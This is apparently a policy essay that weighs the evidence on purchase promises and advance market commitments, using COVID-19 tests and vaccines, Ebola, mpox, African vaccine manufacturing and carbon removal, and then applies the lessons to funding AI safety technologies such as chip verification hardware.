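Experience explains at least part of the difference. Emergency authorization was new in June 2016, so officials had to work out how to take applications, evaluate kits and select laboratories. In 2020 they could reuse those procedures. The tests for both viruses also relied on PCR, so laboratories already knew the technique. South Korea would probably have taken longer if the disease had required an unfamiliar kind of test or if the kits had to be imported.

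The comparison does not rule out expected demand as a cause. Zika spreads mainly through mosquitoes, and a large outbreak in South Korea was unlikely, so a company could expect few sales at home. A respiratory virus spreading in a neighbouring country was a much better commercial opportunity. Companies may have moved faster in 2020 partly because of this, and officials certainly had more reason to hurry.

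*Laboratory Diagnosis and Surveillance*, a 2021 review by Korean medical experts, lists five reasons for the success of testing: skilled staff and good policy, an active market for molecular tests, payment for each service performed, emergency authorization, and cooperation between laboratory doctors and disease control officials. Two of these concern demand that existed before the outbreak. Hospitals and laboratories were already buying molecular tests, so manufacturers had customers, equipment and trained users in place.

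### What delayed testing in the United States

The United States authorized its first test on 4 February, the same day as South Korea, according to *Information about Emergency Use Authorization for 2019 Novel Coronavirus* (2020) from the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC). The American test was the CDC's own kit, while South Korea's came from a private company. By 8 February some American laboratories were complaining that a faulty component in the CDC kit gave inconclusive results. The CDC did not send new kits until late February, according to The Japan Times.

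Other laboratories could not fill the gap. When the government declared a public health emergency on 31 January, hospitals and universities that had developed their own tests faced stricter review than in normal times. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) wanted evidence that each test was accurate before laboratories used it on patients. On 24 February an association of more than 100 public laboratories asked the agency to let its members use their own tests. Five days later the FDA allowed laboratories to start testing before it finished its review. By mid-March more than 35 universities, hospitals and companies were doing so.

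By then the United States had run about 60,000 tests, while South Korea, with less than a sixth of the population, had tested more than 290,000 people. Demand for tests in the United States exceeded supply. Hospitals could not get them even for staff who might have been exposed, and the CDC limited testing to people with known risks partly because it had too few kits. A promise in February to buy tests would have raised the reward for making them, but most laboratories were not allowed to use them.

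Silva and Braunstein argue instead that the United States left testing to the market and that the market failed. That is hard to reconcile with the timeline, because US rules kept most potential suppliers out until 29 February. Unlike South Korea's government, the US government did not invite private companies early or give them a quick way to qualify. Money may have become a larger obstacle after the FDA relaxed its rules, when some laboratories ran short of supplies and trained staff.

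The FDA had a reason to be cautious. A former head of the agency's diagnostics office, quoted in The Japan Times, warned that emergencies attract companies looking for easy money. South Korea accepted the risk of a bad kit and relied on checks after release to catch mistakes.

### A simulation of the policies

*Crisis-driven innovation in the Republic of Korea's in vitro diagnostics industry* (2026), a study in the journal *Osong Public Health and Research Perspectives*, uses a computer model to estimate how much such policies mattered. In the model, companies develop tests, regulators approve them, and laboratories use them as an epidemic spreads. More infections increase demand for tests, which raises companies' revenue and lets them spend more on research.

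The researchers built the model from earlier studies and from interviews with officials and manufacturers. They fitted it to Korean data for 2019 to 2021, including the sales of 197 companies, and left out the effects of vaccines. They then varied six factors one at a time, at about ten levels each. The factors were research investment, collaboration between government and companies, the difficulty and speed of approval, the accuracy of tests, the amount of testing, and social distancing.

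| Change in the model | Infections | Deaths |
|---|---|---|
| Approval is harder to obtain | 67,000 more | Not reported |
| Approval takes longer | 61,000 more | Not reported |
| Tests detect 50% of infections instead of 95% | 280,000 more | 3,500 more |
| Testing falls by 20% | 850,000 more | 10,000 more |
| Testing doubles | 40,000 fewer | 500 fewer |
| Social distancing is 40% as effective | 700,000 more | 8,500 more |
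| Social distancing is twice as strong | 60,000 fewer | 640 fewer |

South Korea confirmed about 630,000 infections by the end of 2021. In the model, slow approval would have added about a tenth to that total, and inaccurate tests would have added more than four times as many infections as that. Doubling testing would have achieved little, but cutting it by a fifth would have more than doubled the number of infections.

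In the model, research investment and closer collaboration also brought tests to market sooner and reduced infections. This is weak evidence that collaboration helps, because the researchers assumed that it shortens development and makes success more likely. The results depend on how well such assumptions describe real companies. Some of the researchers work for KCDC's successor, which also publishes the journal, so they were partly evaluating their own agency's response.

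The most useful result for designing commitments is that investment, collaboration and easier approval all reduced the industry's total revenue, because more products competed on price and fewer people fell ill. Less accurate tests increased revenue, because more people became infected and needed testing. Companies that are paid only for each test they sell therefore earn less when the response works well. The Market Shaping Accelerator described the same problem for antivirals, and a fee for readiness would avoid it.

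None of the six scenarios includes a purchase promise. The model also simplifies the buyers of tests and omits payments by insurers, so it cannot show whether guaranteed sales would have had any effect beyond that of fast approval. The researchers recommend government stockpiling contracts between outbreaks, to keep companies investing when demand is low.

### Fast approval as a substitute for a higher price

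A promise of fast approval can encourage a company to invest, much as a purchase promise can. In the investment condition, an AMC raises P, the price the company receives. Fast approval raises Q, the number of units it expects to sell, because the product arrives while people still need it. It also lowers I, the cost of research, if the company can postpone or avoid expensive trials.

In the invented example, suppose that ordinary approval would require a year of trials costing $1 million, after which the company could sell only 100,000 tests instead of a million. At $10 a test, it would lose $700,000, even if it had known from the start that the outbreak would spread. It would need $17 a test to break even. A government that kept its slow rules would have to offer a top-up of $7 a test to cover the loss they caused, and the tests would still arrive a year late.

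South Korea could rely on fast approval because companies already knew how to make PCR tests, development was cheap, insurance paid for patients' tests, and the news from China made large sales likely. If any of these conditions had been missing, permission to sell might not have been enough. Expected demand still mattered a great deal, but it came from the outbreak and the insurance system rather than from a special promise to manufacturers.

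This combination works only once an outbreak is visible. In 2018 a Korean company had no new coronavirus to design a test for and no sales to expect, even if the regulator promised to act quickly. The country's readiness then depended on research grants, laboratory training and the ordinary market for other molecular tests.

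## Whether purchase promises brought COVID-19 vaccines and later products sooner

A COVID-19 vaccine cost far more to develop than a test kit, and governments promised to buy vaccines in advance rather than leave manufacturers to rely on expected demand. From the spring of 2020, rich countries signed contracts worth billions of dollars for vaccines still in development. Regulators authorized the first ones before the end of the year, although a new vaccine generally takes ten years or more. The purchase promises were large enough to have sped up development, but governments were also paying for research, trials and factories, so the effect of the promises alone is hard to isolate.

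### A mixture of grants, factories and orders

The largest programme was Operation Warp Speed, a partnership between the US health and defence departments that began in spring 2020. By September 2021 the two departments had committed at least $29.8 billion to six vaccine companies and their suppliers, according to *HHS and DOD Transitioned Vaccine Responsibilities to HHS* (2022), a report by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal spending for Congress.

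Some of this money paid for development. The Congressional Research Service's *Operation Warp Speed Contracts for COVID-19 Vaccines and Ancillary Vaccination Materials* (2021) lists Moderna, Johnson & Johnson, Sanofi and Merck among the companies that received US development funding. Merck dropped its vaccine in January 2021 because it worked poorly, and the government bore the loss. The government also paid suppliers to expand, giving the glassmaker Corning $204 million to make another 164 million vials a year and SiO2 Materials Science $143 million to make 120 million coated plastic containers a year.

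Other changes sped up the work regardless of who paid for it. GAO reported in February 2021 that companies combined trial phases or ran them at the same time, and started large-scale manufacturing before the trials had finished. Companies also built on decades of research. *US public investment in development of mRNA covid-19 vaccines* (Lalani, Nagar and colleagues, 2023) traced $337 million in US public funding for the underlying technology before the pandemic, including $148 million for a Moderna vaccine against Zika.

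Lalani and colleagues also found that 92% of the $31.9 billion the United States spent on mRNA vaccines up to March 2022 went on buying doses. This seems to contradict *Preparing for a Pandemic* (Ahuja, Athey and colleagues, 2021), which describes the 2020 deals as primarily push funding. The two differ mainly because the 92% includes doses the government ordered after regulators had authorized the vaccines, too late to influence the decision to develop them. Pfizer's first US order, for example, was only about a tenth of what the government eventually spent on its vaccine.

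### Pfizer and Moderna

Pfizer and Moderna come closest to a comparison between purchase promises and development funding. They made similar mRNA vaccines at the same time for the same buyer, but only Moderna took US development money.

| | Pfizer and BioNTech | Moderna |
|---|---|---|
| US money for developing the COVID-19 vaccine before the first order | None | Up to $955 million |
| First US order | July 2020, 100 million doses for $1.95 billion | August 2020, 100 million doses for up to $1.525 billion |
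| What the payment depended on | Authorization and delivery | Mostly manufacture and delivery, with $300 million dependent on authorization |
| US emergency use authorization | 11 December 2020 | 18 December 2020 |
| US spending by March 2022 | $20.4 billion | $10.8 billion |

Pfizer and Moderna finished a week apart, so a large company evidently did not need a US grant to move fast. Pfizer could finance trials and factories from its other business. Moderna had never brought a product to market, and a promise to pay on delivery would not have covered its expenses before delivery unless investors had been willing to lend against that promise.

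It is harder to say whether Pfizer needed the order. When it announced the contract, its chief executive said the company had already decided to begin clinical work and large-scale manufacturing "at our own risk" (BioNTech 2020), though Pfizer may have expected governments to buy when it made that decision. In the same announcement, Pfizer and BioNTech said they hoped to make up to 100 million doses by the end of 2020 and more than 1.3 billion by the end of 2021. The US order covered less than a tenth of that planned output.

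Pfizer's vaccine did not rely on pull funding alone either. Its German partner, BioNTech, had designed the vaccine, and the German government gave about $445 million towards it, as *“You Shall Not Pass” without a Jab* notes.

By paying early for Moderna's development, the government got a lower price per dose but took on more risk. Pfizer's first doses cost $19.50 each. Moderna's cost up to $15.25, or $24.80 including the development money. If both vaccines had failed, the government would have owed Pfizer nothing but would have lost most or all of the development money it gave Moderna.

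### What the orders could have changed

Ahuja and colleagues doubt that the purchase agreements did much to raise the reward for investing, because by mid-2020 any company with a working vaccine could expect to sell it. The agreed prices were fairly close to the expected average cost, and a successful company could probably have sold its doses for at least as much without an agreement.

The same purchase guarantee is worth far more to a company before an emergency than during one, as a hypothetical example shows. Suppose that in July 2020 a company sees a 90% chance that people will still need its vaccine when it is ready. A guarantee raises its chance of a sale, if the vaccine works, from 90% to 100%. For the owner of the spare plant described earlier, a guarantee that paid every year would raise the chance of a sale in any year from 2% to 100%.

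An order could still help in other ways. Ahuja and colleagues point out that drug companies had lost money on earlier outbreaks that faded, and a contract protected them from losing money that way again. A contract could also help a company borrow or persuade its suppliers to expand. And it made a government less likely to use emergency powers to seize the company's output on its own terms.

In their study of "no regrets" purchasing, Thornton and colleagues give the orders somewhat more credit. They report that the first US agreements with Johnson & Johnson, Moderna and Pfizer totaled $11.92 billion, about twice annual global sales of flu vaccines. They think it reasonable to assume that guaranteed markets of this size affected how much the companies committed, but accept that nobody can separate this effect from the effects of grants, overlapping trials and faster regulation.

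The two views are compatible if the orders had little effect on whether companies developed vaccines but a larger effect on how many doses they prepared to make. A company that expects to sell its vaccine still has to decide, before the trial results arrive, whether to build one production line or five, and it loses much more on five if the vaccine fails or a rival takes the market.

The best example of a purchase promise increasing production is the new 0.3 ml syringe that poorer countries needed for the Pfizer doses the United States was donating. The syringe had no other obvious use, so its makers, unlike vaccine makers, had no other likely customers. Nobody knew how many doses would arrive or whether countries could keep them cold enough. Thornton and colleagues conclude that advance purchase agreements were necessary in this case.

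### What extra capacity was worth

Castillo, Ahuja and colleagues give the most quoted estimates of the benefit in *Market design to accelerate COVID-19 vaccine supply* (*Science*, 2021). They define a unit of capacity as everything needed to supply one course of an approved vaccine a year, from production lines to the staff who give the injections. To allow for deaths and lost schooling, they assume the pandemic was costing the world $1 trillion a month, twice the International Monetary Fund's estimate of lost output. They calculate how much sooner vaccination would end with more capacity, if half of it was available in January 2021 and the rest in April.

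| Yearly capacity | Benefit over two years | Gain from the last billion courses | Months to vaccinate 70% of people in rich countries | Months to vaccinate 70% of the world |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 billion courses | $10.5 trillion | $10.5 trillion | 31.5 | 66 |
| 2 billion | $15.0 trillion | $4.5 trillion | 16.5 | 33.7 |
| 3 billion | $17.4 trillion | $2.4 trillion | 11.5 | 23 |
| 4 billion | $18.8 trillion | $1.4 trillion | 9 | 17.6 |
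| 5 billion | $19.7 trillion | $0.9 trillion | 7.5 | 14.4 |

By one estimate, the world's roughly 3 billion courses of vaccine capacity were worth about $5,800 each on average. Having all of it ready in January 2021 would have added another $1.3 trillion in benefits. Another billion courses of capacity would have been worth $989 each if they had come online in April and $576 each in July, which is still many times the price of a course.

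These figures value capacity regardless of who caused it to exist. In Marginal Revolution's *Market Design to Accelerate Vaccine Supply* (2021), Alex Tabarrok, one of the economists behind the study, writes that purchase promises were worth $2.4 trillion if they raised capacity from 2 billion to 3 billion courses, but he does not show that they did. He puts total government spending on vaccines at perhaps $20 billion, so the promises would have paid for themselves if they had caused just 1% of that gain.

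Ahuja and colleagues estimate the value of building vaccine factories before the trials ended. They compare what governments and companies built with two alternatives. In one, nobody builds until regulators approve a vaccine. In the other, every country invests as much as the researchers, using their model, had recommended in August 2020.

| Capacity built before approval | United States reaches 70% | World reaches 70% | World's gain over building nothing early |
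|---|---|---|---|
| None | October 2021 | September 2022 | – |
| Actual, 3.75 billion courses a year | July 2021 | June 2022 | $1.6 trillion |
| Recommended, 7.12 billion courses a year | March 2021 | October 2021 | $2.7 trillion |

The three-month gap between the first two rows is Ahuja and colleagues' assumption about how long waiting for approval would have delayed the same factories. They consider it optimistic, since going from approval to large-scale production normally takes at least six months. If the true delay was longer, building early was worth more than $1.6 trillion. But that figure also includes capacity that Pfizer and others built at their own risk, so it does not measure the effect of government contracts.

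Both models assume that people use every dose until 70% are vaccinated, but average two-dose coverage worldwide was still only 67% in December 2023, long after supply had overtaken demand. More capacity in early 2021 would have saved lives, because people were then queuing for vaccines. The models probably overstate the value of extra capacity in 2022, when many unvaccinated people did not want a vaccine or could not easily get to a clinic.

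### Paying for factories instead of doses

Both groups of economists argue that governments should have paid for production capacity, not just ordered doses. For example, if a hypothetical plant makes 50 million doses a month and other countries have already ordered 300 million, a country that orders 50 million waits six months before its first delivery. If that country pays for a second production line of the same size, it can have all its doses one month after the line opens, and the line can then help fill the other orders.

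Castillo and colleagues argue that writing a delivery date into an order may not achieve the same result, because dates slip unless the contract penalizes lateness, and no company would accept penalties as large as the harm a delay causes. Trials can run late for reasons the company does not control, such as too few infections among the volunteers. Building a production line is more predictable, so a company can more safely promise to do it.

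Ahuja and colleagues also expect capacity payments to cost less, because a price per dose high enough to attract the least promising company would overpay the rest. They therefore proposed the 85% reimbursement described earlier, plus a bonus for doses delivered in the first three months after approval. They estimated an expected cost of $350 billion for a portfolio of 18 vaccines large enough for the whole world. Reimbursing only 60% would raise that to $418 billion, because the bonus would have to be large enough to attract companies with poor odds.

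The bonus would have been open to any company with an approved vaccine, so it was the part of the plan closest to an AMC. No government adopted it, and Ahuja and colleagues conclude that nobody used a true AMC for COVID-19 vaccines. They suggest this was partly because government lawyers were unfamiliar with AMCs and had no time to learn about them, and partly because another country could have lured away a successful supplier by offering slightly more than the promised price. They add that once a government knows which vaccines are likely to work, separate contracts with bonuses for speed would be much cheaper than one offer to every company.

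### Buying too much and paying too much

Some rich countries had ordered about five doses per person by August 2020, according to Thornton and colleagues, enough to vaccinate everyone more than twice. The United States eventually contracted for 1.7 billion doses for its own use. Of these, 500 million were to come from AstraZeneca, Novavax and Sanofi, whose vaccines American regulators had not authorized by January 2022.

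Buying from several companies was sensible at the time, but likely to produce a surplus. Suppose a country orders enough vaccine for its whole population from each of six companies, each with an independent 30% chance of success. There is an 88% chance that at least one succeeds and the country is protected, and a 58% chance that two or more succeed and it ends up with at least twice as much as it needs.

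That defence does not apply to the later orders. Buyers had ordered 16 billion doses by June 2021, when most of the leading vaccines had already succeeded. Thornton and colleagues say this was far more than people were likely to use, yet buyers signed 43 more agreements for another 4 billion doses over the following months.

Buyers also overpaid, most clearly for masks, gloves and gowns. Prices soared in early 2020, and UNICEF and others signed advance agreements to secure a place in the queue. The high prices drew in so many new manufacturers that supply soon exceeded demand and prices fell back to pre-pandemic levels. Some buyers who signed at the peak paid more and got their supplies only a little sooner. Because prices in this market were free to rise, they gave manufacturers the incentive that a purchase promise would otherwise have provided.

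In a few cases the expected shortage did not occur. In mid-2020, for example, UNICEF bought dexamethasone, a cheap steroid that reduces deaths among severely ill patients, in case demand surged. Many countries already had stocks or their own suppliers, and two years later UNICEF had not used all it had bought.

### Whether rich countries' orders crowded out poorer ones

The most serious criticism of the advance purchases is that they gave rich countries vaccines first. The European Union had enough vaccine for 70% of its people by mid-July 2021. In June 2022, only 13% of people in low-income countries had completed an initial course, according to Our World in Data.

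Whether the orders themselves harmed poorer countries depends on how easily manufacturers could expand. If output is fixed, each dose reserved by one country is unavailable to others. If manufacturers respond to orders by building more capacity, the extra capacity serves other countries after the first buyers are supplied. Ahuja and colleagues describe this with the elasticity of supply, the percentage by which capacity grows when the payment for it rises by 1%. In their model, an elasticity of one-third leads to a price of about $40 for each course of yearly capacity, which many low-income countries could not afford. An elasticity of four-thirds lowers the price to about $10 and roughly doubles the world's net benefit.

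Ahuja and colleagues think supply was fairly elastic, because capacity at the end of 2020 exceeded the early forecasts. But Pfizer said that earlier investment in its supply chain would have let it expand faster, and COVID-19 vaccines of every kind competed for the same vials and equipment, which suggests that supply was less elastic. Rich countries' orders probably hurt poorer countries in the first half of 2021, when output was more or less fixed, and helped them later, when factories built for rich countries had spare doses.

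Governments could reduce this harm before the next pandemic by storing or subsidizing the materials that run short, which would make supply more elastic. Thornton and colleagues suggest that buyers could also pay a small premium for an option to buy later. Options would tie up less supply than firm orders, but they would also give manufacturers less reason to build capacity.

### What COVAX delivered

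COVAX, the international programme that bought vaccines for poorer countries, aimed to deliver 2 billion doses by the end of 2021. Its first shipment reached Ghana in February 2021, 11 weeks after the United Kingdom began vaccinating. Soon afterwards India restricted exports, cutting off COVAX's main supplier, and COVAX did not deliver its billionth dose until January 2022.

Nunes (2025), in *I Think From the Beginning the Ambitions Were Compromised*, attributes the shortage of doses to funding shortfalls and vaccine nationalism, and notes that rich countries had signed their own agreements with the same manufacturers. COVAX was behind those countries in the queue because it had to wait for donors' money.

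By March 2022, COVAX had delivered twice as many donated doses as doses bought under its own agreements. Thornton and colleagues conclude that the agreements signed for poorer countries did not get vaccines to many of them much earlier than donations did. That is a poor result for a purchase promise, since the countries could have received the donations without it.

COVAX's deliveries also came too late to meet peak demand. According to 3ie, an organisation that funds and reviews evaluations, they sped up only in the last quarter of 2021, when people were less afraid of the disease and less interested in vaccination. Some doses arrived close to their expiry date. Gavi told its board that countries at first indicated they would need nearly 550 million doses for 2023, but had requested 120 million by the September deadline.

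COVAX delivered nearly 2 billion doses to 146 economies. When it closed in December 2023, two-dose coverage was 57% in lower-income economies, compared with 67% worldwide, and Gavi estimated that COVAX had averted 2.7 million deaths. Health Policy Watch reports that COVAX's vaccines accounted for three-quarters of the deaths averted in low-income countries. Like the 700,000 lives attributed to pneumococcal vaccine, these are estimates of the effect of the doses, and some countries would have received doses by other routes without COVAX, although the poorest had few alternatives.

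There is a strong case that COVAX increased vaccination in the poorest countries, mostly by distributing doses and raising money for them. There is little evidence that its purchase guarantees led anyone to invent a vaccine, and they probably added little manufacturing capacity while richer buyers were competing for the same output. COVAX also finished with billions of dollars unspent, according to Down To Earth.

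### The Ebola agreement of 2016

In January 2016 Gavi paid the American company Merck $5 million in advance for an Ebola vaccine. In return, Merck agreed to keep 300,000 doses ready for emergencies from that May and to apply for a licence by the end of 2017. The agreement was with one company and came after the vaccine had been invented. Canadian government scientists had designed the vaccine years earlier, Merck had acquired the rights in 2014, and a trial in Guinea had shown in 2015 that it worked.

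The West African epidemic was ending, so Merck had little commercial reason to finish licensing the vaccine or to keep doses it might never sell, and the agreement addressed this problem. When Ebola broke out in the Democratic Republic of the Congo in 2018, health workers could start using the vaccine within weeks, although it was still unlicensed. They vaccinated more than 300,000 people there over the next two years. Merck missed the deadline for its licence application, and regulators in Europe and the United States approved the vaccine only at the end of 2019.

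Merck might have kept some doses without the agreement, because the US government was also funding its work and abandoning a proven Ebola vaccine would have damaged the company's reputation. But $5 million is very little compared with the risk of having no doses in 2018. The agreement worked much like a capacity reservation, because Gavi paid for readiness before anyone knew whether there would be another outbreak.

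### Mpox vaccine

The mpox purchases were for an existing vaccine. The Danish company Bavarian Nordic had developed it against smallpox with US funding, and American regulators had approved it against both smallpox and mpox in 2019. In September 2024, a month after WHO declared an emergency, Gavi agreed to buy 500,000 doses with its First Response Fund, and UNICEF negotiated a price of up to $65 a dose.

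The vaccine and the factory already existed, but the promise may have affected how many doses the company made. In August, before Gavi's order, Bavarian Nordic said it could supply 10 million doses by the end of 2025 if buyers committed in time. The first doses reached the Democratic Republic of the Congo in early September as a European donation, but vaccination there did not begin until October. The country's own preparations therefore delayed the first vaccinations more than a shortage of orders did.

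The longer history of this vaccine is better evidence for buying ahead. It was available in 2024 largely because the United States had spent years paying to develop it (push funding) and then buying a stockpile for a different disaster, a smallpox attack.

### Vaccine manufacturing in Africa

Gavi's African Vaccine Manufacturing Accelerator, which began in June 2024, is closer to a true AMC than anything governments offered for COVID-19 vaccines. It will pay up to $1.2 billion over ten years, much of it left over from COVAX. The terms are public, and any manufacturer in Africa can qualify. A manufacturer receives one payment when WHO approves its vaccine for purchase by United Nations agencies, and a top-up on each dose it then sells through UNICEF's tenders. The accelerator sets no tail price, but manufacturers have to win tenders against cheaper rivals elsewhere, which limits what they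 can charge.

It is too early to judge the results of the promise. For many factories, it comes before most of the spending, because a company that can fill vials today may need years to make a whole vaccine and get it approved. The South African company Biovac, for example, began trials of a cholera vaccine in late 2025 and hoped to have it approved by about 2028.

Even then, it will be hard to know what would have happened without the accelerator. African leaders set a target in 2021 of making 60% of the continent's vaccines by 2040, and development banks and foreign governments were funding factories before the accelerator existed. Some of the subsidized doses will also replace doses that Indian manufacturers would have supplied. The scheme could move production to Africa, which might protect African countries from export bans, without greatly increasing the number of vaccines the world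 can make.

### Frontier's carbon removal contracts

Frontier, the fund that Stripe and other companies started in 2022 with $925 million, promised to buy carbon removal while most of the industry was still at the pilot stage. By the end of 2025 it had announced purchase agreements worth more than $500 million for the removal of over a million tonnes of carbon dioxide, at an average price of several hundred dollars a tonne. Suppliers had delivered only a small part of that removal, since most deliveries were due later in the decade.

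A signed contract is some evidence that the promise is working, because a supplier can show it to lenders when raising money for a plant. But nobody knows how many of the plants will work at the agreed price until suppliers deliver the tonnes.

Some of Frontier's suppliers would have existed without it. Stripe had been buying from young carbon removal companies since 2020, and investors were already backing several that Frontier later chose. Microsoft has bought far more carbon removal than Frontier, and governments have offered subsidies and tax credits. Frontier probably made the most difference to companies using untried methods, which had few other customers willing to pay such high prices.

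### How strong the evidence is

The table shows how strong the evidence is that each purchase promise had an effect, not how large the effect was. "Moderate" means the timing, the terms or a comparison support the claim, but other causes could explain much of the result. "Weak" means an effect is plausible but has little direct support. No case is graded "strong", which would require a good estimate of what would have happened without the promise.

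| Promise | Came before the main investment? | Invention | Capacity | Uptake |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pneumococcal vaccine, 2007 | After research, before much of the expansion | None: the vaccines were nearly ready | Moderate: firms earned more by committing to supply more | Moderate: faster than rotavirus vaccine, but with other advantages |
| Rich countries' COVID-19 vaccine orders, 2020 | Partly: Pfizer and others had already begun | Weak: companies expected to sell a working vaccine anyway | Moderate: orders reduced the risk of building early, alongside grants | Moderate: buyers got doses sooner, partly at the expense of others |
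| COVAX, 2020 | Mostly after richer buyers had ordered | None | Weak: its orders came late and money was short | Moderate: it supplied the poorest countries, often with donated doses |
| Ebola vaccine, 2016 | After the trial, before licensing | None | Moderate: doses were ready for the 2018 outbreak | Moderate: health workers used them within weeks |
| Mpox vaccine, 2024 | No | None | Weak: the factory existed, but orders may have raised output | Weak: donated doses arrived first |
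| African vaccine manufacturing, 2024 | Yes, for many factories | None: most of the vaccines already exist | Too early to judge | Too early to judge |
| Frontier carbon removal, 2022 | Yes, for most commercial plants | Weak: many suppliers had other backers | Weak: contracts help to finance plants, but few have delivered much | Too early to judge |

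## Which AI safety technologies could be bought this way

Since 2025, several writers have proposed purchase promises or large prizes for AI safety technology (products and methods that reduce the harm AI systems might do). Some of these products have the same problem as the spare vaccine plant. A company that makes its AI models harder to steal pays the whole cost, but most of the people a thief could harm are not its customers. Equipment for checking compliance with an AI treaty would have few buyers until governments signed one, which may never happen.

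### What the proposals would buy

The most specific suggestion comes from Delaney's *AI safety prizes*. A sponsor would promise to buy a set number of devices that let an existing data centre run finished AI models (inference) but not train new ones. Alternatively, the sponsor could offer a prize for a working prototype that met targets for cost and quality. Delaney doesn't suggest a price or a quantity.

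*Accelerating R&D for Critical AI Assurance and Security Technologies* (Kraprayoon, 2025) proposes matching the type of funding to the maturity of the technology. Fast grants would fund basic research, while AMCs would help products with clear technical milestones get from prototype to market. Kraprayoon's example of such a product is a secure environment for training large models on a whole cluster of chips.

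Another proposal, from 2026, would have donors top up what AI companies pay for outside audits, secure computing clusters and interpretability tools, which help people understand how a model reaches its answers. A more ambitious proposal would pay billions of dollars for outcomes, such as a given percentage reduction in the risk that someone steals a leading model. Independent forecasters would judge the size of the reduction. The sponsor would first spend a few million dollars on expert advice about which outcomes to reward and what each is worth.

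Fist and colleagues want advance purchases for antivirals, but for verification technology they recommend grants, prizes and shared test equipment, coordinated by a consortium of government, industry and philanthropy. They consider no verification technology mature, and say most of the promising ones don't yet have a working prototype. IFP, the think tank they write for, proposes in a separate essay a three-year research programme of about $30 million to design verification into AI chips.

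In *The UK's next AI bet should be AI verification*, Milton calls on the British government to fund early research and run joint experiments with industry and other governments. Milton runs Amodo, a Sheffield company that develops verification equipment and would presumably also welcome a purchase promise. Milton's preference for grants suggests that likely suppliers such as Amodo need money well before they have anything to sell.

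### The British commitment for AI chips

The UK government has already funded one advance purchase commitment for AI, but it is for faster chips rather than safety technology. In December 2026, Fractile, OLIX and Lumai won contracts worth £146.8 million under what the government's *British AI hardware pioneers backed with over £140 million* (2026) calls an "Advanced Market Commitment". *UK government will buy tech to boost AI sector* reports that ministers had promised to buy inference chips that met set performance standards, an approach they modelled on the purchase of COVID-19 vaccines.

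The contracts are closer to advance purchase agreements than to advance market commitments. The UK government's *UK AI Hardware Plan* (2026) set aside £150 million, so almost nothing is left for a fourth company with an equally good chip. The government's investment fund had also put money into OLIX and Fractile in the months before the announcement, so the government was not an independent judge.

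The scheme shows that a government can describe AI hardware by its performance and commit money before the hardware is in general use. It is too early to say whether the promise made any chip available sooner. All three companies already existed, OLIX had just raised a nine-figure sum, and the government puts the growth of the AI chip market at 30% a year, so there was already demand. The first hardware should go live in early 2028, according to DSIT's *Expression of interest AIRR heterogeneous supercomputer host site selection*.

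For hardware security, which is closer to safety, the same plan uses push funding, with an £18 million research programme.

### Four questions about a technology

The evidence from tests, vaccines and carbon removal suggests four questions to ask before promising to buy an AI safety technology.

- Can the sponsor specify success in advance? South Korea could, because a new test kit only had to match the government's own method.
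- Can a judge check it cheaply? Officials there evaluated the first kit in about a week.
- Do suppliers have to make the product in quantity? The pneumococcal commitment probably increased manufacturing capacity, but it did very little for invention.
- Is missing demand the main obstacle? In the United States in February 2020, a promise to buy tests would have achieved little because the rules kept most laboratories from using their own.

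If nobody can specify or check success, a sponsor should generally use grants. If success can be specified and checked but one solution is enough for everyone, a prize is simpler than a purchase promise. An AMC is most useful when people need many costly copies of something and suppliers hold back because they doubt anyone will buy them.

| Technology | Can a sponsor specify success? | Is it cheap to check? | Do suppliers make it in quantity? | Is missing demand the main obstacle? | Most suitable funding now |
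|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Verification hardware | Partly | No | Yes | Partly; the research is also unfinished | Grants and prizes, with purchases later |
| Chip and model-weight security | Features, but not overall security | No | Yes, for components | Partly | Purchases for government use, and regulation |
| Evaluations and audits | The work, but not its quality | Partly | Yes, as a repeated service | Partly | Service contracts that the AI company does not control |
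| Interpretability tools | For some problems | Yes, for those problems | No | Unclear | Grants and small prizes |
| Alignment methods | No | No | No | No | Grants |

### Verification hardware

AI companies train and run their models on thousands of specialised chips in large data centres. Verification technology would let one party check how another uses those chips without seeing its secrets. The inference-only idea, under which chips could run models but not train them, is part of the AI Futures Project's *AI 2040*, a scenario in which the United States and China agree to delay superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people, until 2040. According to Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A*, each country would move nearly all its AI chips to licensed data centres that the other could inspect and monitor.

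One way to prevent training is to limit how fast racks of chips can communicate. Suppose a model has a trillion parameters, the numbers that determine its behaviour, and each takes up one byte. During training, the racks repeatedly exchange updates of about that total size. If a device limits each rack to 10 megabytes a second, a single update takes about 28 hours. The racks could still answer users, because answers are mostly text, which needs far less capacity. Developers can train with fewer or compressed updates, so the limit would slow training but might not stop it.

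Inspectors can also re-run some of the work. *A system overview for near term low trust AI compute verification* describes a design in which the data centre commits to a record of its computations and inspectors re-run a random sample. If they re-run one piece of work in every thousand, a data centre that hid 3,000 pieces of training work among its ordinary work would have a 5% chance (0.999^3,000) of escaping detection, assuming that re-running a piece of training work always exposes it. Training a large model takes far more than 3,000 pieces, so inspectors can catch it while re-running very little of the work.

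Parts of this technology already exist. Current chips can prove to outsiders that they are genuine and show what code is running in a protected area, as a speaker explains in *Hardware-Enabled Verifiability as a Data Center Security Property*. *Verification for International AI Governance* (2025) concludes that countries could verify many possible agreements without speculative advances, and some of them with existing hardware. The UN's *Verification of Frontier AI* (2025) lists the amount, use and location of computing power among the things that inspectors could verify at the time or soon after.

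But few people are turning the parts into a system that could withstand a determined attempt to cheat. Fist and colleagues estimate that barely 50 people work in the whole field, and Milton counts about 15 full-time engineers. Milton estimates that research on verification for international agreements has cost less than £15 million. Amodo is building a pilot that re-runs computations from one rack of NVIDIA chips, according to its *AI Verification is needed for the US & China*. Another company, Lucid Computing, is testing devices against a government-funded team that tries to defeat them and publishes both failures and successes. Astral Codex Ten reports that the monitoring technology would take one or two years to prepare. That seems optimistic, given how few people work on it and that rival governments would have to trust it.

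Delaney thinks verification is the most promising field for prizes because a sponsor could describe much of what it needs in technical detail. A sponsor could specify a device's cost, its speed and how much it slows ordinary work, but would find it hardest to specify what the device has to prove. Depending on the treaty, the device might have to prove that a data centre does no training, that it runs only approved models, or that it trains only with agreed code and data. Amodo says it needs guidance from governments and companies on which claims matter most.

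Checking a device is also harder than checking a vaccine, because a government that wants to cheat would study the device and look for a way around it. The judge therefore has to pay skilled attackers to test it, and a device that withstands one team may fail against the next.

Of these technologies, verification hardware would probably be needed in the largest quantity. Milton thinks every AI data centre in the world might eventually need it, and factories would have to make and install it quickly once governments reached an agreement. A promise to pay for early production could save months.

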